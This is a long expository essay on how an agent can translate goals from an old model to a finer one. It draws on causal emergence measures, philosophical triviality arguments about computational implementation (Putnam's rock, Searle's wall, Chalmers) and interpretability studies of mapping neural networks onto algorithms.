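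The epistemic reading is not a problem for an agent that only wants a good map, since the agent can use the most informative description without believing that the description has special powers. But a description is informative about particular outcomes. Dewhurst notes that when we coarse-grain, we group states whose outcomes "we are happy to treat as equivalent (for whatever reason)". An agent in an ontological crisis doesn't yet know which outcomes it can treat as equivalent.

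### Groups that hide differences

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) trace two further problems to Hoel's averaging and to the uniform distribution. The first is that a grouping with high EI can make interventions ambiguous, as with total cholesterol. A small chain shows how this happens.

| Present state | Probability of 1 next | Probability of 2 next | Probability of 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
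| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fine model has an EI of 0.805 bits. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.855 bits, more than any other grouping. But setting the system to the group has no definite effect, because the probability of moving next to state 3 is 0.1 if we chose state 2 and 0 if we chose state 1. Hoel's rule gives the average, 0.05, which is right only if we choose the two states equally often. The difference matters a great deal if state 3 is a breakdown that nobody can repair.

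A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper pointed out in a published review that merging states with opposite effects should reduce causal strength, so a search for high EI should tend to avoid it. The ambiguity does lower EI in this chain, keeping the grouping below 1 bit, but the grouping still has the highest EI. Xia and Bareinboim instead keep ambiguous coarse variables and treat the lost detail as extra randomness in the model's background variables.

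The second problem is that the result can depend on whether we coarse-grain the states or skip time steps first. Suppose we want the probability of reaching state 3 from the group within two steps. If we coarse-grain first, the chance of staying out of state 3 is 0.95 at each step, so the answer is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If we first work out two steps of the fine model, the probability is 0.05 from state 1 and 0.13 from state 2, which average to 0.09. The answers differ because the system does not stay evenly divided between states 1 and 2.

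Both problems disappear for lumpable partitions, so Hoel could have answered by restricting the search to those. But that restriction would not break the three-switch tie, because the partitions by a and by b are both lumpable.

### Many scales instead of one

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces the earlier theory and gives up the idea that a system has a single best scale. A computer has circuits, machine code and an operating system, and a brain has neurons, columns of neurons and larger regions. A theory that selects only the scale with the highest EI leaves out the other levels, even when several seem to matter.

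The old measure could also miss a coarse structure. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within whichever block it starts in. In the fine model, the next state shows only which block the system was in, so the EI is 1 bit. Grouping each block into one state also gives 1 bit, so the old measure shows no gain, even though the grouping turns a noisy system into a perfectly predictable one.

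The new version removes the factor log₂ n and scores each scale by its effectiveness, or by a similar quantity built from how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. In the block example, effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. The change also gives Hoel a different reply to Aaronson. With matching distributions, both versions of Hoel's eight-state chain carry 0.54 bits, but the fine model can carry up to 3 bits and the coarse one only 1. Dividing by these maximums gives 0.18 and 0.54, so the coarse model scores higher. The disagreement is then about whether to judge a description by how much information it carries or by how much of its capacity it uses.

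Hoel measures each scale's causal contribution along a path of partitions that begins with the fine model and merges more states at each step. A scale's contribution is the gain in score at its step, and the sum of the gains is the system's causal emergence. In one example with eight states, four of which behave identically, the score starts at about two thirds and reaches 1 when all four have merged, after which further merging adds nothing. Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path. Of two otherwise similar systems, one scores 1.67 bits on this measure, and the other, which has more structure at intermediate scales, scores 2.07 bits.

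The researcher has to choose the path. Hoel allows prior reasons for choosing one, and otherwise recommends ending at the partition with the highest score or, if several tie, the one that merges the fewest states. The path should also be as long as possible and pass only through partitions whose predictions exactly match the fine model's, which answers Eberhardt and Lee's objections. Hoel acknowledges that the method does not yet combine the results of different paths.

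These rules do settle on an endpoint for the three switches, but not on a lamp. The partition by a, the partition by b and the four-state partition by both all have an effectiveness of 0.531, the highest of any lumpable partition. Hoel's tie rule selects the four-state partition, which drops c and keeps both switches the agent was trying to choose between. Reaching that partition takes four mergers, each joining two states that differ only in c, and the mergers can come in any order. After two of them the score is 0.464, 0.475 or 0.506, depending on which states have merged, so equally long paths assign different contributions to the intermediate scales.

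In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) avoid choosing a path by using every partition. They arrange the partitions in a lattice, with the fine model at the bottom and the single-cell partition at the top, and compute the effectiveness of each. A partition's contribution is its effectiveness minus the highest effectiveness among the partitions below it. The partitions with positive contributions form the system's "emergent hierarchy".

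For example, only five of the 52 partitions of a five-state chain contribute. The chain has one state that the system leaves and never returns to, two between which it cycles and two in which it ends up. The partition into these three types contributes the most, as one would hope. Jansma and Hoel can also design systems with a single contributing scale, using cycles in which the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves on with probability 0.8. Merging part of such a cycle brings no benefit, but merging all of it does. In one set of examples, 876 of the 877 partitions contribute nothing.

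So some systems do have a unique emergent scale, but their designers had to arrange it. In the three-switch example, the partition by both a and b contributes 0.021, the amount by which it outscores the full model. The partitions by a alone and by b alone contribute nothing, because the partition by both is finer and scores just as well. The method again treats the two switches alike, and this time it leaves both candidates for the lamp out of the hierarchy.

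Jansma and Hoel also drop the requirement that a coarse model's predictions match the fine model's, and report that checking for a match made no significant difference to their results. Dropping the requirement is reasonable for a survey of a system's structure, but an agent that planned with one of the resulting partitions would again face the ambiguous interventions that Eberhardt and Lee described, so it should check that the predictions match.

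### Does a goal belong at the strongest scale?

There is some reason to expect people's goals to concern scales with strong causal relationships. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat. A reading of 20°C requires the room to be at that temperature, but it doesn't require one exact arrangement of the room's molecules. People who want to control their surroundings have good reason to notice temperature, name it and state their goals in terms of it. Hoel also suggests that scientists and engineers look for models at such scales without realising it.

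Jansma and Hoel connect causal strength to value more directly. They hold that human freedom requires the scale of human psychology to contribute to the workings of the brain and body. On this view, an agent that cares about people's choices has a reason to look at contributing scales first. But the psychological scale only has to contribute, and weaker scales can contribute too.

However, "choose the strongest scale" can give the wrong answer as a rule for translating goals, even when that answer is unique. Suppose switch b kept its value with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. Its EI would rise to 0.714 bits, above a's 0.531, so the rule would select b. But the old lamp kept its state with probability 0.9, which now matches only a. An agent trying to find what it used to care about should look for the best match to its old model, even if that is a fairly unreliable object.

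The grouping with the greatest causal strength can also erase a distinction that matters. In Hoel's eight-state chain, suppose one of the seven noisy states is painful for someone and the other six are not. Grouping all seven gives the highest EI, but it forces the transferred utility to be the same for the painful state as for the other six. An agent that could choose the starting state would still have a reason to spare the person one step of pain, even if controlling the system gains little because it moves among the seven at random.

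Causal strength is also only one of the properties that a coarse description can improve. In Liu and Zhang's example, coarse-graining a polygon improves one measure of its symmetry and worsens another, so whether the coarse version is better depends on the measure. Dewhurst, citing the philosopher Holly Andersen, similarly argues that people with different interests divide the same world into different patterns, even though how efficiently a pattern encodes information may be objective.

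EI takes only transition probabilities as input, so nothing about the agent's goal can affect the result.

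## Does every physical system implement every abstract model?

The three switches had only four exact maps onto the old lamp. Several philosophers have argued that the other ways of grouping the switches' states fail only because the rules about maps are strict, and that under looser rules almost any object fits almost any abstract model. Mallah (2014) notes that, without restrictions on the map, even trivially simple systems could count as running almost any computation.

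Philosophers ask when a physical system implements a computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out the simplest answer, the simple mapping account. This account requires a function f from physical states to the states of an abstract machine. If the machine's rules lead from m₁ to m₂, then whenever the system is in a state that f sends to m₁, its next state must be one that f sends to m₂. So f is a coarse-graining map, and letting the system evolve before applying f must give the same result as applying f and then following the machine's rules. The account is attractive because it uses a well-understood mathematical idea and covers many kinds of computer, but it doesn't limit how f groups the physical states.

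### The pail, the wall and the rock

In the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss pointed out that under a suitable classification of its states, a pail of water standing in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among its inner states (reported by Shagrir in *The Nature of Physical Computation*). This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the right functional organisation is enough for having a mind.

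John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 about the wall behind him. He argued that so many molecules move in a wall that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program. He added that a big enough wall implements every other program too. Searle concluded that observers assign computation and that it is not an intrinsic feature of the world.

Searle gave no proof, but Jack Copeland later supplied one. For any object with enough distinguishable parts, and any algorithm for a standard type of computer, there is a way to label the parts so that the object fits a description of that computer running the algorithm. The labeling can assign a memory register to one part of the object at one moment and to another part at the next. Copeland took this to show that the definition of implementation was too weak, not that walls run word processors.

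Hilary Putnam gave the most exact argument, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem is that every ordinary open system (one that outside influences can reach) implements every finite automaton without inputs. Such an automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each.

Putnam assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, and that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice because it constantly receives signals from natural clocks. The second assumption is more doubtful, since signals from several sources might cancel out, but the theorem would still cover every system that never repeats a total state.

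A rock's states between 12:00 and 12:04 can be mapped onto an automaton that alternates between A and B. Let s₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and define s₂, s₃ and s₄ in the same way for the next three minutes. If A is defined as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock runs through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires. Other definitions map the same four minutes onto a run of a different automaton.

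| Minute starting | Rock's state | Alternates between A and B | Always stays in A | Moves to B and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | A | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | A | B |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A | B |

We can label four states A or B in 16 ways, one for each possible four-letter sequence. The second assumption guarantees that we can choose each label independently. If the rock returned in the third minute to a state it was in during the second, that state would have to count as both A and B.

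The construction works because the definitions use "or", which lets them group s₁ with s₃ even if the two share no physical feature that s₂ and s₄ lack. The only reason for grouping s₁ with s₃ is that the automaton is due to be in A during those two minutes.

### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that, beyond our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world. On Russell's view, we can learn from physics that some relation with a certain pattern holds among unperceived things, but not what the relation is. Newman objected that such knowledge is nearly empty, because a relation with that pattern exists in any collection of the right size.

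To prove this, let R be a relation on a set W, and let V be any set with the same number of members. Pair the members of W with those of V one to one, and write g(x) for the partner of x. Define R′ on V to hold between g(x) and g(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. R′ then has the same structure as R. For example, suppose we knew from physics only that some relation puts four unseen things in order from first to last. Any four pebbles satisfy this description. We can list them in any order and let the relation hold between each pebble and the ones after it, which gives 24 such relations. So we have learned only that there are four things. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that his own claim needed correcting.

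Newman chooses a relation to suit the structure, while Putnam keeps the relation fixed, as one state following another, and chooses how to group the states. An agent that has to translate its goals must still choose how to group the states. But it is less exposed to Newman's objection than Russell was, because its fine model already gives the transition probabilities and its sensors and actions stay fixed.

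### Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals

Most critics of Putnam and Searle reply that implementation takes more than a map. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, developed this reply in the most detail. He argues that a rule such as "A leads to B" must hold whenever the system is in a state that counts as A, however it got there. He does not object to the disjunctions, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could support that objection.

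The rock fails this test even for the transitions that occur. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:01, it might have left s₁ for a state outside s₂. Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but his argument also uses the outside influences during that next minute. Chalmers says Putnam is not entitled to use them.

The rock also fails to implement transitions that never occur. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and each leads to the other. The automaton never reaches them from A, but any system that implements it would go to D if it were in C. Putnam's definitions don't specify which physical states count as C, so he has matched only one run of the automaton (its trace) and ignored the rest of its rules.

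Kemeny and Snell's lumpability condition differs from Putnam's standard in the same way. Putnam's grouping meets the condition over the states the rock visits, since each visited A-state with a successor leads to a B-state. But the condition must hold for every state in the fine model, including those the rock never visits.

Putnam anticipated a related objection and answered that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that his version of the objection doesn't need this notion, because it requires the transition to happen in all or nearly all situations, as a law of nature would.

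Others doubt that counterfactuals matter to the mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program. Tim Maudlin had earlier questioned whether a system's experience could change if someone disabled an idle part that would have acted only in other circumstances. Whatever the answer about experience, an agent making a decision needs the counterfactuals. It has to compare the results of several actions and will take only one, so a map that covers a single history is no use to it.

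### A clock, a dial and a memory

Chalmers then shows that his first requirement is easy to meet. A system needs only a clock, which reliably passes through a series of new states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Here is one way to label such a system so that it implements the four-state automaton.

| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
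|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the system alternates between A and B. If the dial had been at 2, it would have alternated between C and D. With more settings, the same method works for any automaton without inputs. (The clock must never run out of new states, or the last one would have no successor.)

This grouping is lumpable in the strict sense, so lumpability does not exclude gerrymandered cells if the fine model contains a clock of this kind. Lumpability does exclude matching a clock and a dial to the old lamp, because the clock and dial are deterministic and the lamp's next state is partly random.

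Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each run follows a single path until it enters a cycle. With inputs, the path can branch. For example, suppose an automaton switches between A and B when it receives a 1 and stays where it is when it receives a 0. If clock reading 1 counts as A, then reading 2 must count as B after an input of 1 and as A after an input of 0. The clock moves to reading 2 either way, so no labelling of its readings fits both cases.

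Putnam accepted that his theorem does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs. He claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that behaviour, whatever happens inside the system. If so, a theory that defines minds by their inner organisation would reduce to behaviourism, which defines them by what they do.

Chalmers has to concede much of this too, because the labelling becomes possible again if the system has a memory that records every input. In the example, we can count the system as being in A if the recorded list contains an even number of 1s and in B if the number is odd. This gives the right answer for every list of inputs, including those that never arrive. By the same method, a device that always outputs zero, with a dial and a memory attached, implements a machine that tests whether each input is a prime number and then outputs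 zero in either case. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

The memory example is suspicious because the map does all the arithmetic. Someone has to count the 1s to find out whether the system is in A, so the system saves no work. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* argues that the triviality arguments fail for reasons of computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation takes. An agent could similarly refuse maps that take a lot of computation to apply. This would not help it choose between switches a and b, which are equally easy to read, but the power of the map matters in other cases because sufficiently flexible maps can match almost any neural network to any algorithm.

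### Automata with separate parts

To exclude the memory trick, Chalmers uses automata whose states have several components, which he calls combinatorial state automata. He requires each component to correspond to its own region of the physical system. He also requires the system to follow the automaton's transition rules from every combination of the regions' states.

The three switches show why this is much harder to satisfy. Suppose three regions of a wall represent a, b and c, and each region records only its own past. Switch c must next take the value that a has now. If we change the first region's state so that a has a different value, the third region still goes into the same next state, because it contains no trace of the first. So no labelling of the third region's states can be right in both cases.

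If every region recorded the past of all three, as a defender of triviality could propose, the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers infers that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton of this kind has the right causal structure among its parts.

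Each requirement excludes more of the constructions, but none of them separates the two switches that match the old lamp.

| Requirement | Putnam's rock | Clock and dial | Input memory and dial | Tie between a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions hold in unvisited states | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Remains |
| Transitions also respond to inputs | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Remains |
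| Components occupy separate regions | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Remains |

Chalmers admits two faults in the final version. First, it still allows the impossibly large system, which he thinks should not count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that the recorded details be causally relevant, but does not work out either condition. Second, the requirement of separate regions seems too strict, because ordinary computers with virtual memory move data from place to place. But without some such condition, any system that implemented a one-piece version of the automaton would also implement the version with components.

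Shagrir distinguishes strong triviality, the claim that every object implements every automaton, from weak triviality, the claim that every object implements some automaton. He considers weak triviality harmless, since a rock may implement a one-state automaton without being equivalent to a laptop. He thinks Chalmers has gone a long way towards avoiding strong triviality, and he knows of no modified proof that would restore it.

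Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that even under restricted theories of implementation, one system can implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and would ascribe a separate mind to each automaton of the right kind. Counting them all may be acceptable in a theory of mind, but an agent whose old model contained one lamp cannot simply decide that there were two.

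### Which groupings should count?

Another way to stop the triviality arguments is to restrict the cells directly. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Things that share a perfectly natural property, such as a certain electric charge, really resemble each other. The longer a property's definition in terms of perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. Putnam had claimed, in a different argument, that almost any assignment of meanings to our words could make our theories true, and Lewis replied that natural properties are better candidates for what words mean. The same idea answers Newman's objection if only natural relations count.

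Naturalness explains well what is wrong with "s₁ or s₃", but it is hard to apply to everyday goals. Definitions of "the lamp is ON" and its rivals in terms of charge and mass would all be enormously long. As with "grue", the length of a definition also depends on the starting vocabulary, so someone has to say which vocabulary is natural. Even then, "a is 1" and "b is 1" should be equally natural if switches a and b are of the same make. According to Shagrir, Chalmers later mentioned naturalness as a possible extra condition but said it was not obvious how to make it precise.

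Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes a more modest limit, which requires the physical states grouped together to be similar, though not identical. But a rock changes so little in four minutes that s₁ is very similar to both s₂ and s₃, so the states in a cell would have to be more like each other than like the states outside it. This requirement can also exclude good maps. If we measure similarity by the number of switches that differ, the state with all three switches at 1 is closer to the state where only a is 0 than to the state where only a is 1. The partition by a separates the first pair and joins the second, although it matches the old lamp exactly. The agent therefore needs to measure similarity in the relevant respects, but for a goal about the lamp, it is still trying to find out which respects are relevant. The same difficulty arises in the sciences above physics, where members of one kind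 can differ greatly in their physical makeup.

Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, instead considers what the states can do, and requires the realizers of one computational state to be interchangeable. Matthias Scheutz suggests defining implementation relative to an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already groups physical states into types. An agent could do this by allowing only cells that its fine model can describe with a single variable. That would exclude "a differs from b" but keep both a and b, and the goal would depend heavily on the choice of fine variables.

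On a semantic account, a physical system implements an automaton only if its states represent the automaton's states. A rock's states don't, so the account rules it out as an implementation. But the account needs a theory of what makes one thing represent another. An agent that already knew which fine-grained states its old word "ON" represented would have no translation problem to solve.

Mechanistic accounts, associated with Gualtiero Piccinini, appeal to the organisation and function of a system's parts. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018), in *Computational implementation*, start from the apparent fact that digital computers compute and rocks do not, and ask what a system must be like to compute. A condition about function could sometimes justify choosing one switch over the other. If an engineer installed switch a to work the lamp and switch b to work a fan, the agent has a reason to choose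 a. That reason depends on the switches' history and purpose, which their transition probabilities do not include.

Shagrir notes that critics of the simple mapping account disagree about which restrictions to add to it. A philosopher of mind wants a condition that applies to every physical system, regardless of who is looking at it. An agent needs less, because it only has to translate one old model and may have evidence about how that model was used.

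### Transferred utility without restrictions

Suppose an agent wants the lamp to be ON at every step and accepts any of the 2⁸ = 256 functions from the eight switch states to ON and OFF. One function sends all eight states to ON, so every history meets the goal and the agent has no reason to act. Another sends all eight to OFF, so every history fails. Requiring the function to be onto excludes both, but any history that misses at least one of the eight states can still count as a complete success, because a function can send a missed state to OFF and all the others to ON.

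If the fine model also records the step number, no fine state ever repeats, and Putnam's method can map any history to any sequence of ON and OFF. The old model gives every such sequence some probability, so it rules none of them out. An agent that could choose its map after the history occurred could therefore always give itself the maximum score. Making it choose beforehand prevents this, but the choice would still be arbitrary.

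Averaging over all the maps does not help either. For any switch state, exactly half of the 256 maps give ON, so the average transferred utility is always ½ and the agent is indifferent between all its options.

Requiring an exact match to the lamp's transition probabilities leaves four of the 256 functions, on which ON means a = 1, a = 0, b = 1 or b = 0. Two of these four give ON in any state, so the average of U over them is still ½ in every state. If the agent then learns that ON corresponds to a switch being 1, only the maps a = 1 and b = 1 remain. The average is now 1 when both switches are 1, ½ when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so the agent has a reason to prefer some states to others. U has assigned 1 to ON and 0 to OFF throughout, and only the set of permitted maps has changed.

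## Can any neural network be mapped onto any algorithm?

Nobody can test Putnam's claim directly, because nobody can set a rock's complete physical state and watch what it does next. But researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, change any of them and let the rest of the computation run. To find out which algorithm a trained network has learned, many of them look for a map from its internal states (the fine model) to the variables of a simple algorithm (the coarse model). Their experiments show that many maps can fit even when researchers know the fine model completely.

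A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron, and the network calculates them from the layer before. The strengths of the connections between neurons start out random, and training adjusts them.

### Interchange interventions

Psychologists study reasoning about relations with a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D get a yes, while A, B, C, C gets a no. The obvious algorithm computes two variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, and then compares them.

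To test whether a network works this way, a researcher picks neurons that may hold the first variable. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces those neurons' activations with their activations from another input, the source. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the base is A, B, C, C and the source is D, D, E, F. In the algorithm, the swap changes the first variable from "no match" to "match", so the answer changes from no to yes. If the neurons hold that variable, the network's answer should change too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. When yes and no are equally common, guessing scores 50 percent.

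A variable may not sit in any particular neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we guess the first neuron holds x₁. We take the base (0, 1) and swap in the first neuron's activation from the source (1, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs yes. The network has h₁ = 0.60 from the source and h₂ = 0.94 from the base, which add up to 1.54, so it outputs no. The other 15 swaps of this neuron agree with the algorithm, but this one failure shows that the match is not exact.

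The activations in this network are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate equals x₁, the second equals x₂, and every swap agrees with the algorithm. A reversible transformation like this is called an alignment map. The researcher applies the map to the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, applies the inverse map, and runs the rest of the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such rotations. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the rotation in small steps so that the two agree after as many swaps as possible. They applied it to a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the matching task perfectly. The table gives the best accuracy with eight coordinates for each variable.

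| What the algorithm's variables record | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| What the first object is | 52% | 53% | 51% |

It looks as if the network works out the two matches in its first layer and does not use a separate copy of the first object. A search over groups of whole neurons had reached only 60 percent for the first algorithm. As a check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance when the layers were small and rose only when they were far larger than the input. The researchers concluded that the method cannot create new behaviour from random structure.

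### A perfect map always exists

That reassurance applied to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible map and prove that one with perfect accuracy exists for every algorithm and every network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
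2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations makes the network give any answer we choose.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer to every input.

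A layer with two neurons illustrates the proof. By the second assumption, we can choose a map that sends the activations for input n to the pair (n, n). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is the spare. Either coordinate identifies the input, which determines the variable's value. Without a swap, the inverse map restores the original activations, and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct by the fifth assumption.

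Swapping the first coordinate from input 5 into a run on input 2 gives (5, 2), a pair that no input produces, so we are free to decide which activations it corresponds to. We work out what the algorithm would answer on input 2 if its variable had the value from input 5. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that answer, and so do all activations close enough to them, because the output changes continuously. We assign (5, 2) to an unused point in this region. There is always one left, because the region contains uncountably many points and there are only countably many pairs to place. With more variables, the proof repeats this step layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry earlier values forward.

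We have to run the algorithm ourselves to construct the map, so the match between network and algorithm comes entirely from the map, as with Chalmers's input memory. Chalmers and constructive abstraction require separate regions or blocks, but alignment maps relax this requirement by letting each new coordinate depend on every neuron in the layer.

Such a map is useless to an agent that cares about one of the algorithm's variables. On any ordinary input, the map returns the value the algorithm would compute from that input, so the agent could work out that value without looking inside the network. Two perfect maps for the same algorithm can disagree only about activations that no ordinary input produces.

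The theorem describes an ideal case, since real computers round their numbers. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from a limited number of examples.

### Maps for networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps in practice by training reversible neural networks on swaps. On the matching task, rotations gave the familiar drop in accuracy in the deeper layers. The non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers, so the evidence that the network computes the matches in its first layer disappeared. In a network with random connections, the most complex map scored over 80 percent. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network does not solve the task.

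They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), learned the task. But the researchers found perfect maps for untrained models of all four sizes. They could also map the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters onto the algorithm, though less accurately, even though these models cannot do the task. The largest model starts answering correctly after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training.

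One algorithm, the version of the matching task that copies the first object, stayed near 50 percent with every type of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found that the network had not lost the information, because 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. But inputs that agreed on both matches could have almost identical activations, which makes them hard for a map to separate. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99 percent on those examples, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55 percent, even on the training examples. The maps probably failed because they were too simple to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

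A further test distinguishes trained from untrained models. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained one, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation still worked fairly well. So the maps for the untrained model probably depended on the particular names, while the trained model has some structure that applies to new ones.

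### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Multiple explanations can also come from sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list a large share of the candidate explanations. The main example has two layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. We can also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

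The researchers followed the two strategies that people use on larger networks. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. This is an undercount, because they ignored steps spread over several neurons and did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation.

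The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. With only two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy that they classed as minimal. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the interventions did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

Larger networks had more explanations. The table shows how the median changed as the researchers widened the two layers.

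| Strategy | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The researchers trained networks with three neurons per layer on one to six logical functions at once. The number of explanations per function dropped significantly up to four functions, then showed no significant change. This makes sense because a network with more to compute has fewer idle parts to which an explanation can assign a role. An agent's old model may likewise allow fewer maps if it describes many things that must fit together, though nothing in these results suggests that the number would fall to one.

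Méloux and colleagues tested whether the problem persists in tasks larger than XOR, which has only four possible inputs. They used a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

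They are undecided about whether this matters. If an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, several can be equally good. If it has to be the only correct one, current tests are too weak to identify it, and preferring simpler explanations did not single one out either. The problem is more practical for an agent whose goal refers to an intermediate variable, because two explanations with the same outputs may contain different variables.

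### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* but keep a permissive definition of implementation. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe it reversibly and then group the new variables into blocks that behave like the algorithm's variables. The definition depends on which re-descriptions we allow.

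They illustrate this with two circuits for the matching task. The ordinary circuit computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair does, and outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The other circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, but it computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. Its output copies D₂ and ignores D₁. No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this by checking whether D₁ equals D₂.

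| First pair matches (B₁) | Second pair matches (B₂) | D₁ | D₂ | Does D₁ equal D₂? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column always equals B₂, so a reversible re-description turns the second circuit into the first. Interventions become awkward, though. Setting B₁ to 0 takes one change in the ordinary circuit, but to get the same effect in the other circuit, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ to equal 1 exactly when the second pair does not match.

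Many people would deny that the second circuit uses the first one's algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard count it as an implementation because they think causal explanations should show us how to control a system and what would happen if something were different. The re-description does both, and it even lets us change one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others alone. To exclude it, we would need a further standard, such as the naturalness of the variables or a separate theory of what they represent.

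But Geiger, Harding and Icard deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to predict how it will handle new cases or what it will do after more training. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child does so by comparing the two matches, we should expect a child who can tell up from down to succeed with arrows too. A map that fits only the shapes and faces we have tested doesn't support that prediction. They therefore want explanations to use maps that generalize to new inputs, and expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the type of system and the task.

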